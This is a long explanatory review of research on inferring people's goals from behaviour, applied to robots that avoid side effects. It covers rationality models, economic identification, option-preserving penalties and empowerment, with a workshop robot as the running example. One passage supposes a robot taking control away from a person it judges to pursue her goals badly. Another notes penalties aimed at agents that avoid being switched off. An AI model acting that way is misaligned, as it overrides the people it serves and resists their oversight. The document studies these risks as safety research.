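The theorem concerns only behavior, so it does not cover evidence from inside a person's head. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. In this situation, the two goals are exact opposites. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when they are high or when they are low. But the parts of a brain are not labeled, so we would first have to know which part represents her chance of winning.

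### Charity in Davidson and Lewis

Philosophers studied a similar problem in the 1970s under the name *radical interpretation*. An interpreter observes everything a stranger does and says, and has to work out what the stranger believes, wants and means by his words. Any action fits many combinations of these, so the interpreter needs a principle for choosing among them, which philosophers call *charity*.

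Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) proposed interpreting speakers so that most of their beliefs are consistent and true by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought that if we can't find such an interpretation for a speaker, we have no reason to think the speaker has beliefs at all.

David Lewis's 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation" distinguished several principles. One requires that a person's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis calls charity, requires that he believe and want roughly what we would have believed and wanted given his life and evidence. In 1983 Lewis added that interpretation is radically indeterminate if fit with behavior is the only constraint. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a similar claim about goals, stated mathematically.

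In the workshop, Davidson's principle would lead the robot to assume that the woman knows where the kiln is and whether it is free, unless it has evidence that she doesn't. Lewis's principle would also lead it to assume that her goals probably include making things there, since she rents a place in the workshop. Either principle makes it hard to justify saying that she wants nothing, or that she does the opposite of what she wants.

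However, the robot cannot use either principle to determine whether she is an impatient kiln user or a careless bench user, because both are ordinary people. The theorem's proof uses the strange explanations, but the ordinary ones are more likely to mislead a real robot. Lewis's principle also works least well for people who differ from the interpreter, and designers know little about how they differ from bystanders.

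### Learning biases from data

Designers might let a machine learn a rationality model instead of choosing one themselves. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* and found that learning the model still required assumptions.

They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so a machine can apply what it learns about her biases in one task to others. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The assumption is also not enough to separate goals from biases, since someone who always acts in the best way for a goal behaves exactly like someone who always acts in the worst way for the opposite goal. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows her goal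 in some of the tasks.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. There were twelve types of person. Some were rational, some discounted hyperbolically or planned only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type came with and without Boltzmann noise. A neural network served as the planner.

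In one version, the network learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards how a person plans, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. In the other version, with no known rewards, the network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational planner. The researchers then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they fit the behavior. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an agent could earn by planning with the inferred rewards.

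Learning the bias improved the scores. Averaged over the twelve types, the version with known rewards scored 89.5 percent and the version that started from rationality scored 86.4 percent. The same network scored 79.7 percent when it assumed a Boltzmann-rational person and 67.0 percent when it assumed a perfectly rational one.

A neural network is an imperfect planner. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planning method scored 98.1 percent, about ten points more than the networks that learned the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imperfect planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. But in their full results, the exact method scored at least 87 percent for every type of person without noise and only 9 percent for a person who was rational apart from Boltzmann noise. Its average over all twelve types was 71.9 percent, well below both learning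 methods.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the person's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The results for the perfectly rational person show how little a good prediction says about her goals:

| Method | Share of the maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner that starts from rationality | 88.5% | 63.6% |
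| Learned planner with some known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last method made the best predictions but recovered almost none of the reward, while the exact planner made the worst predictions and recovered the most. High accuracy is difficult for any method here because several moves are often equally good. Designers who picked the method with the best predictions would get the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wants.

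Both extra assumptions are hard to justify for a bystander. A robot rarely knows a stranger's goal in any task, and it can't assume she is nearly rational when it is trying to find out how rational she is. These experiments also used 8,000 demonstrations, whereas the robot in the workshop has ten days.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades as *dynamic discrete choice*, which covers repeated choices that affect a person's later situation. A standard example is a manager deciding when to replace a bus engine. The usual model extends random-utility theory to such choices, so it assumes that people always take the action with the highest expected value to them. This is a much stronger assumption about rationality than Armstrong and Mindermann make, but it still doesn't make goals identifiable.

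Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a person's behavior is not enough to determine her rewards, her beliefs about what her actions lead to, and her discount factor all at once. With ten situations and three actions in each, for example, the choice probabilities give only 20 independent numbers, but there are 301 to infer: 30 rewards, 270 numbers for her beliefs about where each action leads, and one discount factor.

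According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), John Rust showed in 1994 that the discount factor cannot be identified without further restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice probabilities cannot separate the discount factor from current rewards unless the analyst restricts the person's preferences.

Fixing the discount factor and the beliefs in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, in this case, two reward functions produce the same behavior if and only if they differ by potential shaping, the transformation that connected goals A and B in the corridor example. Rawat and Rust also point out that an analyst can always fit behavior perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. In the workshop, this would give the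 bench a reward of −0.38 and the kiln −1.14. From these rewards, as from Armstrong and Mindermann's second pair, we would learn only that the woman wants to do what she does.

The standard remedy is a normalization of the kind described earlier, in which the analyst declares the reward of one *anchor action* in each situation to be known. In the bus example, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. The analyst can then work out the other rewards in three steps:

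1. The ratio of two choice probabilities in the same situation gives the difference between the two action values.
2. The anchor's reward, together with how often the person chooses it, gives the value of being in each situation.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next from each action value leaves that action's immediate reward.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous," because a wrong value can also make predictions about a changed environment wrong. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found that such an error can even reverse the sign of the predicted effect of changing the discount factor or where actions lead.

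Other kinds of evidence can replace the anchor. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching a person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies her rewards up to a constant. Like moving the kiln, this method depends on knowing how she chooses. If the rewards are known instead, analysts can sometimes infer beliefs. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and used this to estimate how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

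Even knowing the reward doesn't always reveal an agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer who sees an AI agent's decisions and the rewards that follow, and who can assume that the agent chooses optimally and understands its current environment. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two models of how the disease works fit everything the observer has seen, but they favor opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI would choose for those patients.

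### Can the robot identify her loss?

The robot needs to know only what the woman would lose if the crate blocked the kiln, not everything about her goals. Some questions about a changed environment have a definite answer even when the person's goals cannot be determined.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when data on people's choices identify how they would behave after a change. The data identify that behavior if every reward function that fits them predicts the same behavior after the change. This holds when the change removes one of a person's actions and leaves the others unchanged. It generally fails when the change affects where actions lead.

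In a study of American farmland, two versions of a model fitted farmers' choices equally well and predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses to higher fertilizer costs, sometimes even in opposite directions.

The answer can depend on where the robot puts the crate. In the corridor example, the kiln route is worth 8 to the woman under both goal A and goal B, and the bench is worth 6. If the crate closes off the corridor, it removes the option of entering it, so she goes to the bench under either goal. If the crate stands at the far end, she can still enter the corridor but can't use the kiln. Entering is then worth 0 under goal A and 80 under goal B, so she uses the bench under goal A and walks into a dead end under goal B.

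Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that identifying how a change affects a person's behavior may not be enough to identify how it affects her welfare. When the corridor is closed off, though, the bystander loses 2 under both goals, because potential shaping changes the value of standing at the door by the same amount before and after the crate arrives and so cancels out. If the economists' model is right and the robot knows her discount factor, her beliefs and the scale of her rewards, it can identify what she loses when an option disappears.

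This result doesn't survive uncertainty about the rationality model. Consider again the impatient kiln user and the careless bench user, who both use the bench on 68 percent of days. If the crate blocks the kiln, both use the bench every day, so their behavior is the same before and after. The effect on the woman's welfare depends on how the robot explains her behavior:

| Explanation of her behavior | Effect on an average day of blocking the kiln |
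|---|---|
| She has the kiln goal, and her bench visits are mistakes | She loses 1.27 |
| She has the bench goal, and her kiln visits are mistakes | She gains 1.27 |
| She has the bench goal, and goes to the kiln for good reasons the robot can't see | She loses about 2.0 |

In the second row, the crate helps her by preventing her mistakes. The third row keeps the same goal and the same β but uses the economists' reading, in which a person always has a reason for her choice and removing an option can never help her. The robot's penalty for using the side room is 0.5, so the first and third explanations justify the extra work and the second doesn't.

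An analyst who can't identify a welfare effect can sometimes put limits on it. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, shows how to calculate an interval that must contain the average effect, given the model's assumptions. In the workshop, any interval that covers all three explanations would include both a gain and a loss. Spreading probability over several rationality models wouldn't narrow it, because observing behavior doesn't change the relative odds of models that predict the same behavior.

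In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reviewed methods for inferring travelers' preferences from their routes. They warn that a reward function that reproduces current routes does not necessarily give credible predictions about a toll or a road closure, and they found limited evidence from actual interventions on how well such predictions work.

### Impatience as a mistake or a preference

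In the workshop example, the woman's discounting counts as a mistake, but she might prefer things that come sooner. If so, the bench is worth more to her when she is at the door, and she isn't making a mistake by using it more often.

Moving the kiln can't show which description is right, because both use the same discount in the same formula and so predict the same behavior in every layout. They differ only in whether the robot includes the discount when it calculates what is good for her.

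This makes impatience different from effort. Suppose the woman doesn't discount, but each step of the walk lowers her reward by 1.38. She would again use the bench on 68 percent of days. But if the kiln were one step away, she would use the bench on 12 percent of days, compared with 17 percent if she discounted. If these were the only two candidates, the robot could tell them apart with enough data. Most people would count the effort of walking as something she really cares about.

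A predictable change of mind is a common sign of a mistake. The hyperbolic discounter, for example, plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100. The woman in the workshop discounts by the same proportion at every step, so her preference never reverses in this way. The night before, when both places are further off by the same amount, she also prefers the bench. Her behavior therefore has no inconsistency that would show her impatience is an error. If she said on her way home that she wished she had used the kiln, that would be evidence of an error, but only if the robot assumes that her later judgment counts for more than her choice at the door.

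Economists have often avoided the question by treating people's choices as revealing their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a useful approximation, but object that someone who fails to reach a goal she could have reached did not necessarily want to fail.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which the distinction matters. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably misjudged how long the work would take. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to impatience might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

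The opposite error is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine trying to maximize what a person wants has a reason to take control away from her if it believes she pursues it badly. Suppose the robot is certain that the woman has the kiln goal and that her bench visits are mistakes. Her average day is then worth 7.27, and it would be worth 10 if she always used the kiln. The robot could make that happen by leaving the crate in front of the bench. If she in fact just dislikes waiting, the crate would block the place she prefers.

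## How a wrong inference changes which options are preserved

The robot in the workshop has watched the woman for ten days and now has to put the crate down. An error in its rationality model changes the probabilities that weight her losses in the option penalty, which can change where the robot puts the crate.

### Rewards that depend on other people's goals

The extra reward that Krakovna and colleagues give an agent for keeping future tasks possible is a weighted sum of this sort:

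extra reward = w × the sum over possible tasks of P(task) × V(task)

Each task is to reach some goal state. V is the discount factor raised to the number of steps the agent would need, so it is close to 1 for a task that takes few steps and 0 for one that has become impossible. The weight w sets how much future tasks count compared with the current one. In a deterministic environment, adding a baseline means using the smaller of V for the actual state and V for the state the baseline would have led to. The agent then gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been under the baseline.

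In one of their tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a bystander who will eat it, while the agent has an unrelated task. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode. With one, it left the sushi alone, and in other tests it also avoided breaking a vase and pushing boxes into corners. When the agent used a neural network to estimate the values rather than calculating them exactly, it interfered with the sushi an average of 0.05 times per episode with the baseline and 0.64 times without it.

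Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal state the same probability. They suggest that later work could learn the distribution from human feedback. A posterior would then replace the equal probabilities, and the penalty would depend on a rationality model. Because the future tasks are the agent's own, a crate in front of the kiln counts as little harm if the robot is strong enough to lift it aside.

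Alamdari and colleagues use the values of other people instead. When the agent finishes its task, it receives its own reward plus one of three quantities multiplied by a weight, the *caring coefficient*. In the table, V(end) is what a person with a given goal can expect from the state the agent leaves behind, and V(start) is what she could have expected before the agent acted.

| Version | Quantity added |
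|---|---|
| Expected | The sum over goals of P(goal) × V(end) |
| Worst case | The lowest V(end) among all goals with a probability above zero |
| No credit for improvement | The sum over goals of P(goal) × the smaller of V(end) and V(start) |

They illustrate the difference with six agents who enter a grid by different doors, each wanting to play with the same doll. The first agent has to decide where to leave it. With the expected version, it leaves the doll near most of the others. With the worst-case version, it places the doll to minimize the distance for whoever is furthest away. With the third version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six.

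The main test environment is Craft-World, the grid in which two agents need the same key to make a box. When both act at once, the first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so it returns the key once its caring coefficient exceeds 1/90. When the coefficient exceeds 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first agent to the second and leaves their total unchanged at −58. When the agents act one after the other, a first agent with a high coefficient loses 12 points by carrying extra wood to the factory for the second, and their average reward falls.

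The first agent knew for certain that the second needed the key. If it had instead inferred a probability for this, and its caring coefficient was 0.05, it would return the key only if that probability was above 0.22. If it wrongly inferred a probability of 0.1, it would leave with the key, just as an indifferent agent would.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), a later paper by the same group, suggests that some variant of inverse reinforcement learning might supply the probabilities. The penalty would then be subject to every difficulty of inferring goals.

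There is a good argument for weighting objectives by probability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes avoiding side effects as a game in which a person tells an AI system its true objective only after it has begun to act. Until then, the system does best by maximizing its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. But a system that does this keeps options open only for objectives it still finds plausible, so it matters a great deal how it ruled out the others.

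### Where the robot leaves the crate

In the workshop, the best the woman can still get depends on her goal and on the place the robot chooses:

| Place for the crate | Kiln goal | Bench goal | Robot's own penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the kiln | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| In front of the bench | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| In the side room | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |

When the robot blocks the kiln, she loses 4 if she has the kiln goal and nothing if she has the bench goal. Her expected loss is therefore 4p, where p is the probability of the kiln goal. If the robot blocks the bench, her expected loss is 4 × (1 − p). With a caring coefficient of 1, the robot blocks the kiln when p is below 0.125, blocks the bench when p is above 0.875, and uses the side room in between.

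| What the robot assumes | p after ten days | Expected loss, kiln blocked | Expected loss, bench blocked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it keeps its prior) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Side room |
| The correct model (discount 0.8, β = 0.5) | 0.78 | 3.1 | 0.87 | Side room |
| No discount, β = 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 4.0 | Blocks the kiln |
| No discount, β = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 3.3 | Side room |

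The robot with the undiscounted model at β = 0.5 does worse than a robot that had never watched the bystander. It saves itself 0.5 but takes away an option worth 4 to her. She does not use the kiln every day, so her average loss with her present habits is 1.27, which is still more than the robot saves.

If the model leaves out the discount, the robot's decision changes at a β of about 0.12. The robot blocks the kiln when the odds for the bench goal exceed 7 to 1. After the ten days those odds are exp(16β), which reaches 7 when β = ln(7)/16.

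Under the worst-case version, the robot blocks the kiln whatever it has seen, as long as both goals have some probability. The lowest value in both the kiln row and the side-room row is 6, but the robot's own penalty reduces the side-room value to 5.5. Both lowest values come from the bench goal, since a person with that goal can get 6 either way. A person with the kiln goal has more to lose, but the rule doesn't account for this because it compares only the value each person has left.

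These figures assume that she makes the best of whatever options remain. Krakovna and colleagues make the same assumption when they value tasks, while Alamdari and colleagues also allow for people who make mistakes. Suppose the robot also uses its undiscounted model at β = 0.5 to predict what she would get. Blocking the kiln then reduces that amount by 3.52 under the kiln goal and raises it by 0.48 under the bench goal, because she can no longer go to the kiln by mistake. With the expected version, the robot would now block the kiln at any p below 0.24, or below 0.14 if it did not count improvements. Using the rationality model for prediction therefore makes the robot less careful, as using it for inference did.

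### The wrong option, or too little caution

The robot that blocks the kiln is still trying to protect her. It calculates that blocking the bench would leave her worse off by 4, so it leaves the bench free. Counting her open options would not distinguish blocking the kiln from blocking the bench, because either choice leaves one of the two open.

Raising the robot's caring coefficient would hardly help, because its estimate of her loss is so small that the coefficient would have to be about 370 before the robot chose the side room. Adding up her daily losses for as long as the crate stays would hardly help either, since the crate would have to stay for more than a year.

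Lowering β helps, but only because the robot has a cautious alternative, the side room. If the side room is full, the robot has to block either the kiln or the bench, and using a model without the discount, it chooses to block the kiln at every positive β. With the correct model, the robot blocks the bench and leaves her the kiln, the option she values most.

Even with the side room free, a low β only delays the mistake. At β = 0.1, one more visit to the bench on the eleventh day would bring the odds to 7.4 to 1, and the robot would block the kiln. At her actual rates of use for each place, this would typically take about two weeks at β = 0.1 and about four weeks at β = 0.05.

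With the correct model, the robot also stops using the side room after about two weeks, when p passes 0.875, and then puts the crate in front of the bench. Confidence is reasonable when the evidence supports it, and it saves the robot unnecessary work, but the undiscounted model makes the robot confident for a bad reason.

### Protecting too much, or leaving something off the list

Assuming too low a β can also make a robot do unnecessary work. Suppose a different woman has the bench goal, does not discount and has a β of 0.5. A robot that correctly assumed her β and lack of discounting would see her use the bench once, reach odds of 7.4 to 1 in favor of the bench goal, and stop using the side room. A robot that assumed β = 0.01 would need to see her at the bench 49 more times than at the kiln, which would take about nine weeks. Until then, it would do extra work for every crate to protect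 a kiln that she hardly wants, and a robot that assumed β = 0 would do this work indefinitely.

The robot bears that loss in this example, but in other cases other people might. In another grid world by Alamdari and colleagues, one agent's shortest path to the exit crosses another agent's garden. When the first agent cares a little about the garden's owner, it walks around the garden. When it cares ten times as much, it takes a penalty of 50 to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the longer path too.

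Changing β can't make the robot protect an option that none of the listed goals uses. Suppose the robot could also leave the crate in front of the sink, with no extra work. Neither the kiln goal nor the bench goal gives the sink any reward, so blocking it has zero expected loss under every posterior, and the robot always prefers the sink to the side room. If the woman needs to wash her tools, she will find the sink blocked even if the robot has modeled her impatience perfectly. Assigning equal probability to every reachable state, as Krakovna and colleagues do, would at least put the sink on the list.

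### What people leave undisturbed

A robot might learn about missing items from the room itself, using the method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In that paper's main example, Alice sends a robot across a room and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Relatively few ways of moving about the room leave the vase intact, so an unbroken vase is evidence that Alice cares about it.

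The method scores each possible reward function by how likely it makes the present state:

P(state | goal) = the sum of P(history | goal) over all the histories that end in that state

The maximum-causal-entropy model of Alice's choices gives the probability of each history, so the robot still needs a rationality model to infer what she may have done.

Robots using the method succeeded at five of six tests in small grid worlds. They avoided the vase and a toy train, gathered apples after seeing two in a basket, and kept the train supplied with batteries. Two methods that penalize change without inferring goals failed the harder battery test because they treated using up a battery as damage. The robot that inferred goals behaved correctly in that test, although the reward it inferred was partly wrong. One battery was missing and the train was running, which fits wanting the train to run about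 as well as disliking batteries, and the method inferred some of each.

In the sixth test, a vase stood far from any route that Alice would sensibly take. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could not infer her preference from its condition, and broke it. Both penalties for change protected the vase. The inference method also protected it when the robot did not know where Alice had started, because some of the histories the robot considered passed close to the vase.

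This limit especially affects bystanders, because a robot often goes where they seldom go. The paper also mentions things that people need but have never had to arrange, such as oxygen in the air. A sink that nobody has ever blocked might be like the distant vase, if nobody has had a reason to put anything there.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, presents a general scheme in which the state of a room counts as a choice people made among the states they could have produced. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have chosen to stay off the carpet.

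Later work makes the approach more practical. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses learned models to generate possible pasts in a physics simulator, where listing every history is impossible. Its algorithm can reproduce a particular skill from a single state. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) adds up pasts of every length, so it doesn't have to assume how long a person has been acting.

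### When the crate changes the evidence

Once the crate blocks the kiln, the woman's bench visits carry no information about her goal. If the robot takes the crate into account, its posterior probability that her goal is the kiln stays at 0.0003 while the crate is there.

A robot that doesn't account for the crate does worse. It treats each bench visit as a choice of the bench over the kiln, so at β = 0.5 the odds for the bench goal grow by a factor of 7.4 a day, whereas they only doubled before the crate arrived. After ten more days, the odds are about 1.4 trillion to 1. If the crate were then moved, she would have to use the kiln 14 more times than the bench to bring the odds back to even, compared with 4 more times before the crate arrived.

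A correct rationality model does not prevent this error. Suppose another member leaves a pallet in front of the kiln and the robot doesn't detect it. Even with the correct discount and β, the robot would lower its probability of the kiln goal from 0.78 to 0.10 after 13 days of bench visits. It would then no longer avoid putting its own crate in front of the kiln.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies errors of this type. A *choice set* contains everything a person could have done, and the robot's version is misspecified if it differs from the person's. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

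Simulated people demonstrated routes through grids containing lava and a goal. Each person picked the best route in her own choice set, but the robot interpreted her route using a different set. Regret is relative to a robot that knew her real choice set, so a negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help. Each average covers 24 cases, and "best" means the best route in either set.

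| Choices the robot assumes she had | The best route was open to her | Only the robot thinks the best route was open |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | 0.04 | Impossible |
| Too many | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every group, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The average of 2.06 comes largely from a few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7. In those cases, the person's route was the worst one in the robot's set, so the robot took it as evidence for the opposite of what she wanted. The 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign because swapping the two choice sets reverses the sign of the regret whenever she would pick the same route from both.

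Freedman and colleagues conclude that a robot should lean toward assuming that people had many options. If a person had at least two options and the set the robot assumes includes all of them, that set usually includes something worse than what the person picked. This limits how wrong the robot can be.

That safeguard does not cover the blocked kiln. The woman can only choose the bench, but the forgetful robot thinks she can also choose the kiln. If her goal is the kiln, the bench is the worst option in the robot's set, so each visit to the bench makes the robot less confident in her true goal. The error comes from assuming she has more choices than she does. If her goal were the bench, the same mistake would make the robot more certain of something true, so it would seem useful until the robot met someone whose goal was the kiln.

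The baseline can then make the mistake permanent. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door on its way to the store. The wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. If the baseline is reset at each step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, the broken vase becomes the default as soon as the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close it. They recommend comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. In the workshop, a robot that reset its baseline every morning would treat the blocked kiln as normal. Even if the woman told it her goal, it would gain nothing from moving the crate.

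### Experiments that come close

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the rationality model used to infer goals and then records which options the agent preserves, though there may be recent exceptions. A few experiments change a related assumption and measure what happens to the people affected.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* tests a robot that has the wrong value for the number of steps that Alice, the bystander, had been acting and planning for. When the assumed number was too small, the robot remained unsure what she wanted and did worse. When it was too large, the robot still learned what to leave alone, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that she wants it intact. But the robot stopped gathering apples, because it inferred that someone who had picked only two in 100 steps didn't want them much. It was also wrong about her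 choice set, since it counted full baskets among the outcomes she could have produced when she hadn't had time to fill them.

The researchers concluded that the inference did no harm because, at worst, the robot performed about as well as it would have with its original instructions alone. That is reassuring only when the alternative is a robot that ignores side effects. In the workshop, the alternative is a robot that keeps its prior and uses the side room, and the wrong inference leaves the woman worse off than that robot would.

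A kitchen experiment in the 2022 version of Alamdari and colleagues' work varied what the agent assumed about other people's abilities. After cooking with peanuts, an agent that judged the next cook's needs by its own took one step to wipe the kitchen down. The next cook was allergic to peanuts and could not use the kitchen. An agent that knew about the allergy took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the next cook lost nothing. In another test, a tall agent that imagined itself as the next cook put the salt on the top shelf, and a shorter cook needed an extra step to get it.

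Klassen and colleagues describe the case most like the workshop. Their robot cooks a meal with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, and must then put everything away. A person will come in later for either the utensils or the dishes, and the robot considers the two equally likely. The person can't see into closed cupboards and looks first where things used to be. A robot that knew this put everything back in its original place, which took four extra steps. A robot that assumed the person could see everything put it all in the cupboard such a person could reach fastest. Someone who wanted the utensils then lost a step looking in the wrong place.

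That loss is small, but the person in this test was willing to try a second cupboard. In another test, the person looked in only one, which the robots' models did not predict. A robot designed without regard for others had moved the dishes, and the person never found them. The robot that had put everything back caused no trouble, even though its model of the person was wrong, because returning things to their places suits people who search in many different ways. The robot that assumed perfect sight also did no harm, but only because the person wanted the dishes, which it had left in their usual cupboard. If she had wanted the utensils, she would not have found them.

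The researchers wrote the people's policies by hand and gave the robots fixed probabilities for what those people wanted, so no robot had to infer a goal from behavior. The losses came from wrong assumptions about what people can see or do. To test the effect of a wrong rationality model in the workshop, researchers would have to let the robot infer those probabilities from people with known biases, first with the right model and then with a wrong one. They could then compare what each person could still reach afterward.

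## Measures of options that infer no goals

Because an agent cannot infer a bystander's goals from her behavior alone, several researchers have proposed that it skip the inference and protect her general ability to do things, whatever her goals are. The robot in the workshop would then have no posterior over her goals that could be wrong. It might still need a rationality model, because what a person can achieve depends partly on how she goes about it.

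### Random goals in place of inferred ones

*Attainable utility preservation* uses random goals where other methods use inferred ones. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a set of randomly generated reward functions alongside its task. They penalized any action that changed how well the agent could pursue them:

reward for an action = task reward − λ × (sum over the random reward functions of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|) ÷ scale

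Q is the most reward the agent could still earn under one of the random reward functions. The weight λ sets how severe the penalty is, and the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the rewards. Gains in Q count as much as losses because the designers also want to penalize the agent for avoiding being switched off, which makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

Two of the five grid worlds in the tests contained a person. In one, she paced across the agent's path. An ordinary agent ran into her, which removed her from the grid, but the penalized agent went around her. In the other, a pallet was moving toward the person, and the penalized agent did not stop it. A variant that compared each state with the starting state, instead of with doing nothing, stopped the pallet. The agent normally had 30 random reward functions, but five were enough.

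In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) got similar results with a single random reward function in a game with billions of states. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the penalized agent earned 11 percent more reward than an agent without the penalty and caused 61 percent fewer side effects.

This method needs no model of human rationality, because Q describes what the agent itself could do. For the same reason, it protects a bystander only as part of the agent's environment. So it shares a weakness with Krakovna and colleagues' future tasks, as both give little weight to a crate that the robot can lift aside.

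Designers could apply the same idea to the woman's abilities. Suppose the robot gives the bench and the kiln each a random value between 0 and 10 and assumes she can have whichever is better. The better of two such places is worth 6.67 on average and a single one is worth 5, so blocking either one lowers her expected value by 1.67. Using the side room carries a penalty of 0.5, so the robot always uses it. Her impatience can't mislead this robot, because nothing she does affects its decision.

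The protection weakens as the number of places grows. With five places of this kind, blocking one causes an average loss of only 0.33, so the robot would block the kiln as readily as any other place. Because it has no information about what she wants, it treats the places as near substitutes.

The weight λ is also hard to set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method offers no principled way to choose it and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. The paper proposes adjusting λ during operation to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a target.

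### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. It is the *channel capacity* between her actions and later states:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(action; later state)

I is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning her action reduces uncertainty about the later state. In the workshop, her action determines where she ends up, and choosing the bench and the kiln with equal probability gives the maximum of 1 bit. If the crate blocks either place, her empowerment falls to 0.

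The even split does not predict what she will do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, note that the choices that achieve the maximum differ from what an agent actually does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call those choices a device for scoring a state. Empowerment therefore contains no rationality model, and to compute it an observer needs to know only which actions a person has and what those actions lead to.

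Even a measure of options that infers no goals can require a model of the bystander. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, based on what her actions really do, from *subjective* empowerment, based on what she believes they do. If she wrongly thinks the kiln is broken, she has 1 bit of objective empowerment and no subjective empowerment. A robot meant to protect the control she thinks she has would need a model of her beliefs.

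Measures that ignore goals count all influence alike. A panel of eight light switches offers 256 settings, or 8 bits. A robot that blocked the kiln and installed the panel would have greatly increased the woman's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment may give her unlimited influence over things that serve no possible goal, rather than an arrangement in which she could reach every goal she might have.

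They also prove that if a person would reliably reach whichever of many distinct goals she pursued, her empowerment must be high. A designer can therefore infer high empowerment from the ability to reach many goals, but can't infer that ability from high empowerment. In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures they compared were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

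### Effective empowerment and predictable people

Maximizing the mutual information is hard in large environments, so researchers often measure it under a person's actual behavior instead. This measure is called *effective empowerment*, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the original *potential empowerment*. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment (*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

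Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to maximize effective empowerment, which they estimated from recorded actions and later states. They did not have to specify what the person wanted or how rationally she pursued it. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated person scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that inferred rewards. These results are a good argument for skipping the inference, although they tested no real people.

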